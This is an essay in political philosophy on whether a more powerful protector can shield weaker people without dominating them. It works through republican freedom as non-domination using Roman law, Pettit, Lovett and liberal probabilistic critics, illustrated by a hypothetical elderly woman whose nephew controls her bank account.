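# Whether a More Powerful Agent Can Protect Weaker Ones Without Dominating Them

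## Why protecting someone can mean ruling them

In republican political philosophy, a tradition of thought about freedom dating back to the Roman republic, the standard example of an unfree person is the slave of a kind master. The master never beats the slave and lets him go where he likes, choose his work and keep what he earns. The slave may live better than many free labourers. Republicans still consider him unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's permission, which the master can withdraw at any time.

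A kind master is usually also a protector. He feeds the slave through a bad winter and keeps robbers away, and he can do both because he commands the household, including the slave. People have long asked whether a stronger agent (the protector) can shield a weaker one (the protected party) without that kind of command. They have asked this about parents, guardians, kings and colonial governments, and some now ask it about AI systems more capable than the people they serve.

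Roman law distinguished slaves from free people by status. A slave (*servus*) lived under the will of a master (*dominus*), while a free person (*liber*) had no master. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) points out that for the Romans a slave was unfree however much latitude the master gave. *The Institutes of Justinian* (translated by Moyle, 1913), a sixth-century textbook, states that the condition of all slaves is the same. It also records that the emperor Antoninus Pius made masters answerable for killing their own slaves and ordered masters guilty of intolerable cruelty to sell the slaves they had abused. Those slaves got a new master, perhaps a gentler one, but not their freedom, and the emperor insisted in the same order that the powers of masters should continue undiminished.

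The Roman texts support more than one idea of freedom. Justinian's lawyers defined freedom as the natural power of doing what one pleases unless force or law prevents it, which is closer to being left alone than to having no master. Republicans took their idea from the definition of slavery as subjection to another person's dominion. The historian Quentin Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2002) traces how later readers reasoned from that definition that, if everyone is either slave or free, a free person must be under nobody's dominion. English parliamentarians used the argument against Charles I. Later in the century the republican Algernon Sidney wrote in his *Discourses* that liberty consists solely in "an independency upon the Will of another". He added that if subjects really held their liberties by royal grace, Magna Carta should have included a clause keeping it in force only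 as long as the king pleased.

This kind of dependence changes how people behave even when the master makes no threats. Skinner retells Tacitus's account of the senators under the emperor Tiberius, who competed to propose the most abject motions though nobody forced them to. Tiberius used to remark on how ready these men were for servitude. Like the senators, a slave with a kind master still depends on him, and so has reason to study his moods.

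### Ruth and Daniel

A more ordinary, hypothetical case helps clarify the terms. Ruth is 78. She understands her choices and their consequences, so she is competent, but she is forgetful and sometimes pays the same bill twice. She has savings of 300,000. Her bank has authorized her nephew Daniel to see every transaction on her account, make payments and stop hers. Daniel is honest and fond of his aunt. Suppose at first that nobody reviews what he does and that neither Ruth nor anyone else can overrule him.

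Daniel *interferes* with Ruth, in Pettit's sense, when he removes one of her options, replaces it, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. He removes an option if he blocks a gift to her grandson. He replaces it if he lets the gift through but cuts her weekly allowance by the same amount, because a gift with a penalty is a different option from a gift without one. He misrepresents it if he tells her that the account is nearly empty. He does not interfere if he tells her that the gift is unwise and gives true reasons, because she still has every option she had before.

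*Domination* is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. (Philosophers disagree about what counts as a check.) *Non-domination*, the republican idea of freedom, is the condition in which nobody holds such power over you. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the difference with an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who identified liberty with the absence of interference. Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion. Even if he never does, people can walk through only because he allows it, and Pettit calls this standby control. Daniel has standby control of Ruth's savings. Managing one's own affairs and having access to material resources are both on Pettit's list of basic liberties, and he holds that someone dominated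 in these is unfree as a person, not just in a single choice.

The two leading republicans, Pettit and Skinner, would disagree about Ruth's freedom if she forgot that Daniel has any authority over the account. On Pettit's view she would still be dominated, because people can live under a power they know nothing about. Skinner holds that dependence restricts liberty only when people are aware of it, so on his account Ruth might be freer when she forgets than when she remembers. That is hard to accept, because Daniel has the same power over her whether or not she remembers it.

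*Paternalism is* interfering with someone against their will for their own good. Daniel acts paternalistically if he stops a payment because he thinks Ruth will regret it, but he merely interferes if he stops it to preserve his inheritance. Domination is a position a protector occupies rather than something he does, so Daniel could dominate Ruth for ten years without ever acting paternalistically. The question of when paternalism is justified is separate from whether the person practising it dominates.

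Two legal terms describe people in positions like Daniel's. A *guardian* is a person or body with legal power to decide for another, the *ward*. Justinian's lawyers took over an older definition of guardianship as "authority and control over a free person", which the law grants in order to protect someone too young to defend himself. They saw no contradiction in calling the ward free while putting him under another's control. A *fiduciary* is anyone who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Daniel is not a guardian, because no court has found Ruth unable to decide, but he is a fiduciary if the law requires him to use the account for her good. That duty restricts what he is allowed to do, but it prevents him from misusing the account only if somebody enforces it. Roman magistrates made many guardians give security against mismanagement, but they excused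 a guardian named in a father's will, reasoning that the father had already had every chance to test the man's honesty.

### Three kinds of protection

Ruth's savings are exposed to other people, to bad luck and to Ruth. The protector needs a different power in each case.

If a caller poses as the bank's fraud department, Daniel can block the number, report the caller to the police or ask the bank to refuse the receiving account. These steps require power over the caller and the payment system, but none over Ruth. States protect people in the same way on a larger scale. Pettit lists criminal, tort and contract law, along with family and employment law for relationships in which one side tends to have more power. Fraud is a difficult case, though, because the victim makes the payment herself. If the caller has already persuaded Ruth and the police cannot find him, the only thing left to stop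 is Ruth's own payment.

Protecting someone against misfortune takes power over things. If the boiler bursts or Ruth falls ill, she needs money, medicine or a plumber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018), disease and bad weather dominate people only metaphorically, because domination is a complaint against other human beings. Pettit treats natural obstacles as limits on what a person is capable of doing. They can leave Ruth without an option, but they do not put her under anyone's will. A rescuer might, because someone who controls a thing she needs and cannot get elsewhere can set terms. Pettit wants welfare laws partly because people in need may otherwise sign contracts that leave them at another's mercy.

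Now suppose that Ruth wants to put 80,000 into a friend's restaurant. Nobody is cheating her and nothing has broken. Daniel can argue with her, which takes no power, but if she is unmoved, he can protect the money only by stopping her. Even if he does this indirectly, by talking to the bank, Ruth loses an option she had. Once persuasion has failed, protecting people from their own choices always takes power over them.

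A single job can combine these kinds of power. Pettit imagines lifesavers hired by a council to watch a beach. They have plans for rescuing swimmers who are carried out to sea, get cramp in deep water, or drift towards sharp rocks. Carrying out those plans takes training and a boat. If they also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the beachgoers, however good their judgement and however much they cared about preventing drownings.

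### The argument

The difficulty about protecting people much weaker than oneself comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. A protector can protect someone effectively only by having power to interfere with them.
2. Power to interfere with someone dominates them unless they can check it.
3. A much weaker party cannot check the protector.
4. Therefore anyone who effectively protects a much weaker party dominates them.

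If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and it applies to Daniel as well as the slave's master. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Someone who accepts it can still argue that the protection is worth the domination, but that position is uncomfortable because most theorists consider domination inherently unjust.

The first premise, taken literally, is false of a good deal of protection. Blocking a fraudster's number or mending Ruth's boiler takes no power over her. One way to escape the argument, then, is to confine protectors to work of that sort and leave people's own choices alone. But the means of restraining third parties rarely work only on third parties. A police force that can arrest Ruth's burglar can also arrest Ruth. A defender of the argument can therefore fall back on a weaker premise, that effective protection brings power to interfere, whether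 or not the job needs that power. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who took the side of the American colonists, made this point about governments in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777). He wrote that people who look to an unaccountable ruler for safety escape little plunderers "by constituting a set of great plunderers". To escape the argument this way, one has to show that the protector's tools can be made narrow, like the lifesavers' boat.

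Some people reject the second premise because they think unused power does not dominate anyone. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, argued this in *Some Observations on Liberty* (1776), a reply to an earlier tract of Price's. The colonists' friends complained that king and Parliament could take away the colonists' lives, liberty and goods. Wesley replied that they had not done so, and that the colonists were free until they did. He compared the complaint to telling him he had no money now because someone might take it tomorrow. By that reasoning, Ruth has both her 300,000 and the freedom to spend it until Daniel blocks a payment. Wesley is right that the money is hers today, whatever Daniel decides. But even today, her freedom to spend it depends on Daniel letting each payment through.

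Price insisted on this distinction between being free and happening not to suffer oppression. He wrote that people under the power of masters are not free, "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". Yet he also granted that if there were people on whose wisdom and goodness we could absolutely depend, "they could not possess too much power", and he thought that subjection to God was the same as complete freedom. These views are hard to reconcile. If kindness cannot make a master's power harmless, it is not obvious why perfect kindness should, unless Price objected only to masters who were unreliable.

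Philosophers of care have argued for a modern view similar to Wesley's. Pettit has said that where there are no laws, both caring and uncaring parents dominate their children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Friedman and Eva Kittay object that this is unfair to carers, and they want to call power domination only when someone abuses it or tries to. Victoria Costa replies that a woman who avoids interference by ingratiating herself would then not count as dominated, which seems wrong.

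One can also agree that unchecked power dominates but reject the second premise, by denying that the protected party must control the check. In his earlier work, the political theorist Frank Lovett argued that power stops being dominating once it is reliably constrained by effective rules that everyone concerned knows, even if the people under it had no part in making those rules. On this view, Daniel does not dominate Ruth if a court audits him every quarter on published terms, even though she cannot start an audit or influence its result.

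That leaves the third premise, that the weak cannot control the strong. Citizens are far weaker than their state, but Price thought they could control it through representatives whom they freely choose for short terms and can hold to account. Similarly, Ruth can control Daniel without being as powerful as he is if she can cancel his authority with a letter, or take him before a judge who will reverse what he did. These checks work only for people able to use them. An infant cannot write the letter, and on a bad day Ruth may not notice that she has a reason to write one.

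The judge or the auditor can restrain Daniel only by having the power to overrule him, and anyone who can overrule his decisions about Ruth's account also has power over that account. Pettit, writing about the state that protects citizens from one another, calls this the problem of "guarding against that guardian".

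## How to tell whether a protector's power is domination

Before anyone can decide who should check Daniel, they need to know what would count as checking him. In *Republicanism* (1997), the book in which he gave freedom as non-domination its name, Pettit set three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it has:

1. the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
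3. in choices that the other could otherwise make.

The first condition concerns what Daniel is able to do, so he can meet it without ever stopping a payment. The third condition excludes choices that Ruth does not have. A veto over buying a yacht she could never afford would give Daniel no hold over her.

The second condition has caused the most argument. By "arbitrary", Pettit meant in 1997 that nothing forces the person interfering to follow the interests of the person interfered with, as that person judges them. He cannot have meant "random", because a slave who learns to predict his master's moods is no freer for it. Nor does the word mean "discretionary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, Congress does not make Americans less free by giving the Federal Reserve discretion, provided that the bank must answer for the goals it pursues and the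 means it uses.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The old word was misleading because people usually take arbitrary power to mean power used without good reasons. A father who has a sound reason for every order is not arbitrary in that sense, but there may be nothing to stop him from giving bad orders tomorrow. The old word also encouraged readers to think that Pettit was offering a moral test, in which power counts as domination when using it would be wrong.

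The philosopher Christopher McMahon read him that way and objected that, where reasonable people disagree, whatever a properly run government permits would count as non-dominating simply because the government permits it. Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, replied that domination is a matter of fact. People with different values can agree on whether anything controls a husband's power over his wife, even if they disagree about how bad it is when nothing does. He imagined a society whose shared religion puts wives under their husbands' power and in which people are not disposed to object. The government there has no mandate to step in, but the husbands still dominate their wives.

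### Three accounts of unchecked power

On the *procedural* account, rules are what check power. Lovett defended this view against Pettit in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012). He imagined a society in which one group has most of the power and uses it for its own benefit. The other groups cannot unseat it, so they ask only for a written list of its privileges and independent judges to enforce the list. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will still favour it. Lovett thought this alone would reduce domination. He even said that South African apartheid might have stopped dominating people if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still have oppressed them.

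That conclusion is hard to accept, but the idea behind it has some merit. Christopher McCammon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of domination, imagines a man who can harass his neighbour however he likes. Then their society introduces a rule that he may put the neighbour in the stocks but may not whip him. The rule is unjust, but what happens to the neighbour no longer depends entirely on the man's opinion. McCammon calls power "deliberatively isolated" when it is guided only by its holder's own sense of what is best. He adds that a group can make rules in the same isolation, as white Americans did under the Jim Crow segregation laws.

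The *democratic* account, which Pettit now holds, requires that the people subject to a power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key for a day at a time, but he does so on terms that she set. If he instead kept the key because he had decided that she drinks too much, he would dominate her even if he meant well, because she does not control his good will. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) makes this point about a similar case.

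Control is harder to identify when millions of people share it, because hardly any individual citizen controls the state in a meaningful sense. Pettit answers that each citizen should have an equal share of influence over it. Critics reply that appealing to a fair share brings back the moral judgements he had tried to keep out of his definition of domination.

On the *substantive* account, power is unchecked if nothing forces its holder to serve the interests of the people under it, even if the holder happens to serve them. This was roughly Pettit's view in 1997, and Samuel Arnold and John Harris (2017) argue that it was his best view. Pettit also held that a private person must follow the interests of the particular individual affected, so Daniel could not defend himself by pointing to what the family wants or what most 78-year-olds want.

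The table shows whether Daniel dominates Ruth on each account under four arrangements. Ruth's interests here are the ones she would state herself.

| Arrangement | Procedural | Democratic | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews Daniel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel must obey published rules that he and the bank wrote to protect the family's inheritance | No | Yes | Yes |
| A court's auditor reverses whatever goes against Ruth's interests, by standards he keeps secret | Yes | Yes | No |
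| Ruth can reverse any decision through a published procedure | No | No | No |

The published rules satisfy Lovett's account because Daniel cannot depart from them and Ruth knows what they are, but they do not satisfy the other accounts because Ruth had no say in them and they serve her heirs. The auditor makes Daniel do what Ruth would want, but she cannot call in the auditor, dismiss him or predict his decisions, so she has neither control nor a known rule to rely on.

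The auditor also shows why Pettit's change of wording matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he chose "uncontrolled" only because it is clearer, and his view stayed the same. In 2006 he did describe forcing someone to follow your interests as a way of controlling them. Usually, if someone is forced to follow your interests, you also control them. But when the auditor does the forcing, Daniel has to follow Ruth's interests without being under her control, and she depends on the auditor much as she used to depend on Daniel. That seems a good reason to prefer the democratic account for an adult who can speak for herself.

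The substantive account also has to settle who decides what Ruth's interests are. If her interests are whatever she would say they are, an auditor enforcing them must make Daniel release the 80,000 for her friend's restaurant. Arnold and Harris refer instead to what is good for people as citizens. Applied to Ruth, that standard could require Daniel to block the payment, and blocking it would not count as domination. Berlin warned against this sort of reasoning. He distinguished coercing a man for a good he cannot see from claiming that, because it is good for him, he is not being coerced.

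Relying on what people say can miss domination, however, because someone thoroughly brainwashed may sincerely endorse whatever his master does. Infants have no stated interests, so the objective version is more attractive when the protected party is a child.

### Whether unused power dominates

All three accounts concern the power a protector holds, whether or not he uses it. Some philosophers would call it domination only once he uses or abuses that power, mainly because they worry that the power to interfere is so common. A very strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, and a gifted talker could persuade gullible people to part with their savings. If having such power were enough, nearly everyone would dominate nearly everyone else, and domination would hardly be worth complaining about. McCammon calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

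Defining domination only by what a powerful agent can do seems to conflict with ordinary usage. If Columbus had sailed along the coasts of the Americas without landing, Europeans would still have had the ships and weapons to conquer the people there, but it would be odd to call this European domination. The political theorist Ian Shapiro gives the example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the black ones. A theory that looks only at what the bully can do seems to imply that he dominates all the smaller children equally.

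Having a power means more than being physically able to do something. A carer is physically able to push a patient down the stairs, but she cannot do it with impunity if the police would arrest her for it. On some accounts, whether her power is domination depends on whether she could abuse it with impunity. On these accounts, the law helps determine whether a carer dominates a patient, and a nurse does not dominate her patients just because she is physically able to hurt them.

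On Pettit's view, you are dominated when it is possible *for* a particular agent to interfere with you now, not when it is merely possible *that* some agent will one day be able to. Daniel can stop Ruth's payments today. A hacker who might break into her account next year does not yet have any power over her, though she has reason to take precautions. Pettit also requires the agent to know that it can interfere. If the bank had authorized Daniel without telling him, he would have the means to interfere but, on Pettit's view, not yet the power.

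Pettit separates the worry that someone will probably interfere from the objection to being in his power at all, and the same distinction applies to the bully. Every smaller child can object to being in the bully's power. The black children also have a very good reason to expect a beating, which makes their situation worse even if he has the same power over all of them.

McCammon prefers to narrow the kind of power that counts. He thinks a dominator needs "impositional power", the ability to make refusing a demand worse for someone than complying, however unwelcome the demand. The gifted talker lacks this power, since people can turn him down. Daniel probably has it, because if he can cut off the money for Ruth's food and heating, he can make her agree to a great deal.

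Most writers accept that someone can dominate you without doing anything to you at the moment, but they disagree about whether he must already have used his power on somebody. For example, an employee whose boss has never threatened him may do what he is told because he has seen the boss sack several colleagues at will. Some theorists think that domination needs a history like this. That condition would be a poor guide to judging protectors, because no new protector would meet it, and Ruth needs to know what Daniel could do before he does it to anybody.

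### Degrees and basic liberties

*Micro-domination* (Lazar, 2021) lists several ways domination can get worse, and they all apply to Daniel. Ruth could find it harder to get away from him, for instance if no other bank would take her. He could get stronger means of interfering, as a violent husband does when the law stops punishing assaults at home. His power could spread from large payments to the weekly shopping, or reach choices with more at stake, such as whether she can pay for an operation. Pettit would add how hard the power is to use and what Daniel risks by using it. Daniel dominates Ruth less if he needs a second signature and risks prosecution than if he can freeze the account from his phone.

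Pettit allows that dominating any choice may be somewhat bad, but he says one agent dominates another *person* only when the domination affects the basic liberties. These are the choices that people in a given society need in order to live well there, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to make. The list changes with technology and culture, so a Roman citizen's would have differed from Ruth's. The law must also define the liberties so that everyone can exercise them at the same time.

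Pettit has a historical reason for drawing the line here. Roman writers cared about the status of a free person, which citizens held equally and which never required equality in every trivial choice. The limit also reserves the complaint of domination for serious cases. A neighbour who refuses to lend you a screwdriver is not your master, and neither is someone who takes the last seat in a café. If Daniel could decide only which picture appears on Ruth's bank card, he would dominate that choice without dominating her. Being a free person is all-or-nothing, while power comes in degrees, and Beaumont notes in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* that Pettit uses a version of each idea.

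Lazar objects that small powers add up. He takes the idea of micro-domination from Tom O'Shea, who describes a psychiatric inpatient whose nurses decide when he may use the phone and whom he may spend time with. No single decision matters much or is worth taking to a tribunal, but together they give the nurses control over his life. Lazar imagines a committee checking the nurses' powers one by one. It approves the powers to set dinner time and bedtime. The power to decide when a patient may use the toilet is more doubtful, but perhaps the committee approves that too and finds no problem overall.

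Suppose Daniel could refuse only payments under 20. Ruth would hardly notice if he refused one taxi or one lunch, but if he did it all year, he would be deciding whom she sees and how often she leaves the house. Lazar grants that Pettit could accept that small powers add up in this way, since nothing in Pettit's theory requires looking at powers separately. But people who use the theory as a checklist are likely to miss the problem. Looking at whole relationships would help, though this is hard to do in advance because nobody knows how long a patient will stay on the ward or a worker in the job.

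### The eyeball test

Complete protection against interference is impossible, so Pettit proposes the eyeball test to judge when protection is adequate. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye and nobody's power to interfere gives them good reason to be afraid or deferential. The test does not require protection against trivial penalties, and the protection need not always come from the law. The prospect of losing the whole town's respect may be enough to stop a rich man from bullying his tenants.

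Applying the test means looking at how people behave around someone with power. Flattery is one sign of domination. Pettit denies that anyone can gain freedom by "cozying up to the powerful", and someone who finds it prudent to do so is probably not free to begin with. Self-censorship is another sign. An employee whose boss could sack him for his politics may keep quiet at election time, even if the boss has always let people speak. Ruth might praise Daniel's judgement more than she thinks it deserves, or avoid mentioning the restaurant until he is in a good mood.

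These signs can mislead in both directions. Pettit points out that a timid person may be afraid without good reason, and that a brave one may be defiant despite having every reason to be afraid. Ruth might insult Daniel at lunch every Sunday because she has forgotten that he can freeze her account. Deference can also have other causes. Her grandson may flatter her in the hope of a present, and Ruth may be especially nice to Daniel because she is lonely and wants him to visit more often.

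This is why Pettit asks whether people have *good reason* for fear or deference, based on a power of interference, and not whether they feel it. The refinement answers the counterexamples but makes the test less useful for finding domination. To know whether Ruth has good reason to fear Daniel, one has to know what he can do to her and who can stop him, and anyone who knows that can already mostly tell whether he dominates her. Flattery and silence are still reasons to look into an arrangement that seems fine on paper, but cheerfulness doesn't show that domination is absent.

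### Whether equals can dominate each other

Domination may not require unequal power, so making the weaker party stronger may not end it. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2018) imagines a Wild West where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first is almost certain to kill. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law punishes the killer. Everyone has the same power, yet everyone lives at the mercy of everyone else, so Schmidt concludes that they all dominate one another. Lovett used to think that domination required unequal power, but dropped that condition in light of Schmidt's arguments.

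MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, rejects the conclusion that two equally matched gunfighters dominate each other. Theorists usually describe domination as mastery or servitude, and as a loss of the standing to look others in the eye, and none of this fits the gunfighters. MacRae also thinks that a definition wide enough to include them no longer captures what a kindly slave master and a benevolent despot have in common, and makes it harder to hold that domination is always objectionable on its face. He insists on unequal power as a separate requirement, but leaves open what part unchecked power should play in the definition.

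Those who think domination requires inequality must specify which kind. Dorothea Gädeke, who thinks of domination in terms of social status, discusses a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber has the upper hand for a few minutes, but law and custom still favor the slaveholder. Gädeke says that the robber has only an opportunity to interfere and does not dominate. Pettit disagrees, because the victim is subject to the robber's will while the opportunity lasts.

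MacRae is right that the gunfighters' complaint differs from the slave's, since none of them is anyone's inferior. But each stays alive only because the others allow it, and republicans originally called the slave of a kind master unfree because the slave depended on the master's permission. Whether or not the gunfighters' situation counts as domination, it is a poor model of security.

Suppose Ruth's bank tries to balance their power by letting her freeze Daniel's salary whenever she likes. The threat of a freeze might well keep him from blocking the restaurant payment, but such a threat works only if the person making it can still act after being wronged, which Schmidt's gunfighters cannot. Ruth could also fail to notice the block, or be too fond of Daniel to retaliate. Even if she did retaliate, the restaurant would not get its money. The arrangement also gives Daniel reason to watch his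 aunt's moods, as she watches his.

Pettit wrote in 2006 that giving people the means to protect themselves or retaliate could reduce domination overall, but might also waste a great deal of effort in an arms race. Ruth would do better with the power to reverse Daniel's decisions about her own money, which would end his power over her without giving her power over him.

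## Whether good will or self-restraint is enough

On Pettit's view, Daniel would still dominate Ruth if, instead of letting her reverse his decisions, he promised never to stop a payment that she understands and wants to make. Letting her reverse his decisions may seem heavy-handed, because he is honest and fond of her, he means the promise, and anyone who knows him would expect him to keep it.

Pettit holds that ending domination takes an *external check*, a limit on the protector that does not depend on his good will. In a passage from *On the People's Terms* that Simpson quotes, he says such a check can remove the option of interfering, as the bank would if it stopped taking Daniel's instructions, replace it with a worse option, as the threat of prosecution does, or keep it out of the protector's mind. In 2008 Pettit made an exception for an inner obstacle that disables someone as a phobia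 does. If Daniel panicked so badly at the thought of contacting the bank that he could not do it even if he wanted to, Ruth would be as safe from him as if the bank had cut him off. A conscience is different, because someone who decides to ignore his conscience usually can.

Pettit's reason is that a will can change. Someone who sincerely believes that interfering is wrong may still do it out of weakness or malice, and nothing would then stop him. Daniel might fall into debt, or slowly come to think his aunt is a fool. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that for Ruth to be free, she must be protected even if Daniel does want to interfere, however unlikely that is.

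This is a demanding requirement, as one of Simpson's examples shows. A young Dalit in rural India draws water from a well that upper castes also use, in a place where people have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Suppose every villager has come to reject the caste system, and he now draws water without thinking of danger. Only their convictions keep the villagers from attacking him, and they could give those up. Simpson argues that the man is still unfree by Pettit's standard, and concludes that the standard is wrong, since nobody can live without relying on other people's virtue. Lovett and Pettit answer that people who might conceivably band together do not yet have the power to interfere. That answer does not help Daniel, because he can stop a payment by himself.

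### Risk and power

Many liberals think Ruth should worry about how likely Daniel is to interfere. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson defended this approach in "Freedom from Fear" (2007), and Carter and Kramer had already included probability in their accounts of liberal freedom. *Being Free, Feeling Free* sums up the shared idea that people are unfree in proportion to how likely someone is to actually interfere with them.

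Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, explains how Carter and Kramer measure a person's overall freedom. They look at the combinations of actions the person can perform, now and later, and weight the future ones by the probability that nobody will interfere. Combinations matter because a highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. On this account, a kind master reduces a slave's freedom in two ways. There is some chance that he will interfere later, and the slave may be free to do something that enrages him but not free to do it *and* escape punishment. Similarly, Ruth might be able to insult Daniel or to pay for a taxi, but not both.

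This captures much of what republicans complain about, but it makes the slave's unfreedom depend on what the master happens to be like. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept this consequence. Boccacci, who defends the liberal conception, admits that it can give strange results. His example is a slave whose master rarely asks her for anything and gives her plenty of resources to use as she likes. She has no skills, and if her master freed her, she would be destitute and other people would constantly get in her way. Measured by the actions open to her, she has more freedom as a slave than she would have if freed.

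Boccacci also quotes a case from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin, similar to Pettit's doorkeeper, that shows where republicans and liberals disagree. Tania could keep Sue out of the only lift to Sue's flat, and no law would stop Tania, but she always steps aside. Republicans think Sue would be freer if Tania were not there, while de Bruin's liberals think Sue is equally free either way, because Tania never blocks her.

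Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in 2008. Bryan (2021) reports in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* that Pettit called his position "bounded probabilism". On this view, probability matters when considering the hacker who might one day break into Ruth's account, but not when considering Daniel, who already has the power to stop her payments.

Pettit also objected that the probability view lets people free themselves by flattery. If Ruth praises Daniel's judgement and laughs at his jokes, he is less likely to turn on her, so on this view she becomes freer. Pettit credits Berlin with a similar objection to Thomas Hobbes's view that people are unfree only when something blocks what they want to do. By that definition, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison.

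Kramer has a good answer to the point about flattery. If Ruth must flatter Daniel to keep her money, she has lost the option of keeping it without flattering him, and his measure counts that loss. But this answer works only for protectors who would punish someone for not flattering them, so it doesn't address a protector who would almost certainly never interfere, however rude Ruth was.

Suppose that Daniel, with nobody checking him, has a 1% chance each year of turning on Ruth and interfering with her, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. Her chance of going ten years without interference is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that he interferes at least once. A worse man has a 5% chance of turning on her each year, but the bank blocks him nine times in ten, so the yearly risk is 0.5%. A saint with nobody checking him poses a yearly risk of 0.1%.

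| Protector | Chance he turns on Ruth in a year | Chance he succeeds if he tries | Chance of interference over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, unchecked | 1% | 100% | 9.6% |
| A worse man, blocked nine times in ten | 5% | 10% | 4.9% |
| A saint, unchecked | 0.1% | 100% | 1.0% |

Ruth is by far the safest with the saint. But on Pettit's view, the saint dominates her more than the worse man does, and the worse man doesn't dominate her at all if the bank's check is good enough to pass the eyeball test.

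This result doesn't refute Pettit, because non-domination isn't supposed to measure danger. Republicans like Lovett and Pettit want to make interference as unlikely as possible *if* the protector comes to want it, no matter how unlikely he is to want it. That probability is in the third column of the table, where the saint does as badly as Daniel. The republican complaint is therefore about how far Ruth's safety depends on someone else's character, not how safe she is.

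Ruth could therefore agree that the saint dominates her and still sensibly choose him. This is a problem for republicans, who make freedom from domination their central political value. If Ruth cared only about that freedom, she would have to pick the worse man and accept almost five times the risk.

In practice, Ruth can find out the bank's rules, but she cannot tell by looking at a man whether his yearly chance of turning on her is 0.1% or 5%. Without a check, the worse man would have a 40% chance of interfering over ten years. If there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that her supposed saint is as dangerous as the worse man, she is safer with the worse man and the bank's check. Checking the saint as well would cut her ten-year risk from 1.0% to 0.1%, if the check works equally well on him and the checkers pose no danger themselves.

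This may be why the two theories disagree less about laws than about individuals. Carter claims that republican and liberal freedom lead to the same judgements about how free people are and how to make a society freer. Moen (2020) argues in *The Republican Dilemma* that this holds for Pettit's version of republican freedom, because the protections Pettit wants also reduce interference. The theories disagree about a particular nephew who is already known to be trustworthy, but a legislature has to write rules for every nephew with access to an aunt's account, so either theory gives it reason to require checks.

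### Whether domination makes freedom less valuable

Boccacci looks for a position between the two. He thinks domination reduces the *value* of people's freedom and often, though not necessarily, how much of it they have. He distinguishes several reasons for valuing freedom, and argues that each is weaker when we have that freedom under a master.

One reason is that freedom is useful for getting other things. Boccacci imagines a slave who can have lunch now and coffee later, or the reverse. Lunch is worth 5 to her now and 10 later, while coffee is worth 7 now and 15 later. She would do best to have lunch first, for a total of 20 instead of 17. But if the master may call her away before she gets the second item, she may have coffee first, because it is worth more than lunch now. Being subject to someone's unpredictable will makes it harder to plan.

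On those figures, having the coffee first makes sense only if the chance of being called away is over 60%. Under a saint, the chance would be far lower. Boccacci also admits that some slaves learn to predict their masters well enough to plan around them. So this loss also depends on probability, and Ruth would hardly suffer it under a saint.

Freedom is also valuable because it helps people think for themselves, and a kind protector can damage that ability without interfering at all. In one of Boccacci's examples, a slave may follow any religion she likes without being punished, but she adopts her master's out of fear, deference and a sort of admiration. In another, a housewife's benevolent husband lets her do what she wants, but she has come to believe that she is too incompetent to look after herself. This is a serious worry about protectors in particular. If Daniel were always there to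 catch Ruth's mistakes, she might stop trusting herself with decisions that she could make well.

Still, not everyone under a saint's power loses confidence, and the argument that applies most generally is about status. Boccacci says that a slave may have every basic liberty and still not be a free citizen, because she has those liberties only as a concession. This gives republicans much of what they wanted, though they consider the loss of that status itself a loss of freedom. We object to the same fact whether we describe Ruth as less free or say that her freedom is worth less.

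Boccacci thinks his description has the advantage of distinguishing the harms that different dominators do. A woman with a violent husband may be able to predict him better than a worker can predict her boss, yet suffer more in other ways. He says republicans have to treat both women simply as unfree. That is unfair to Pettit and Lazar, who both allow that domination can be better or worse, but distinguishing the harms is still useful because it shows exactly what someone has lost.

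All these positions have trouble with powerful people who are far away. Kramer imagines a "gentle giant" who is clever and strong enough to subjugate everyone in her village, but who loathes the idea of interfering with anyone and so goes to live in distant hills. The chance that she will ever restrict anybody's liberty is effectively zero, and Kramer thinks it is absurd to call the villagers unfree. Boccacci agrees, and says that her power lacks the effects that make mastery bad. But it is not clear that his view allows this. If having liberties only with someone's permission is enough to deprive a slave of the status of a free citizen, it should deprive the villagers of that status too, since the giant could come back and do as she liked with them.

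The philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a similar objection against Pettit. In his example, an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because maintaining them is his hobby. Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus grants that he was a little less secure than he had thought, but finds it odd to say that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

Some republicans reply that domination requires a social relationship in which people take one another's possible reactions into account, and that the general has no such relationship with Gaus. Bryan rejects this reply because people can be subject to a power they know nothing about. He accepts that the general makes people unfree and thinks this is less absurd than it sounds. The general can hold the world at his mercy only because the protections against him are weak: weapons laws are lax, nobody tracks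 decommissioned missiles, and many countries could not stop an attack.

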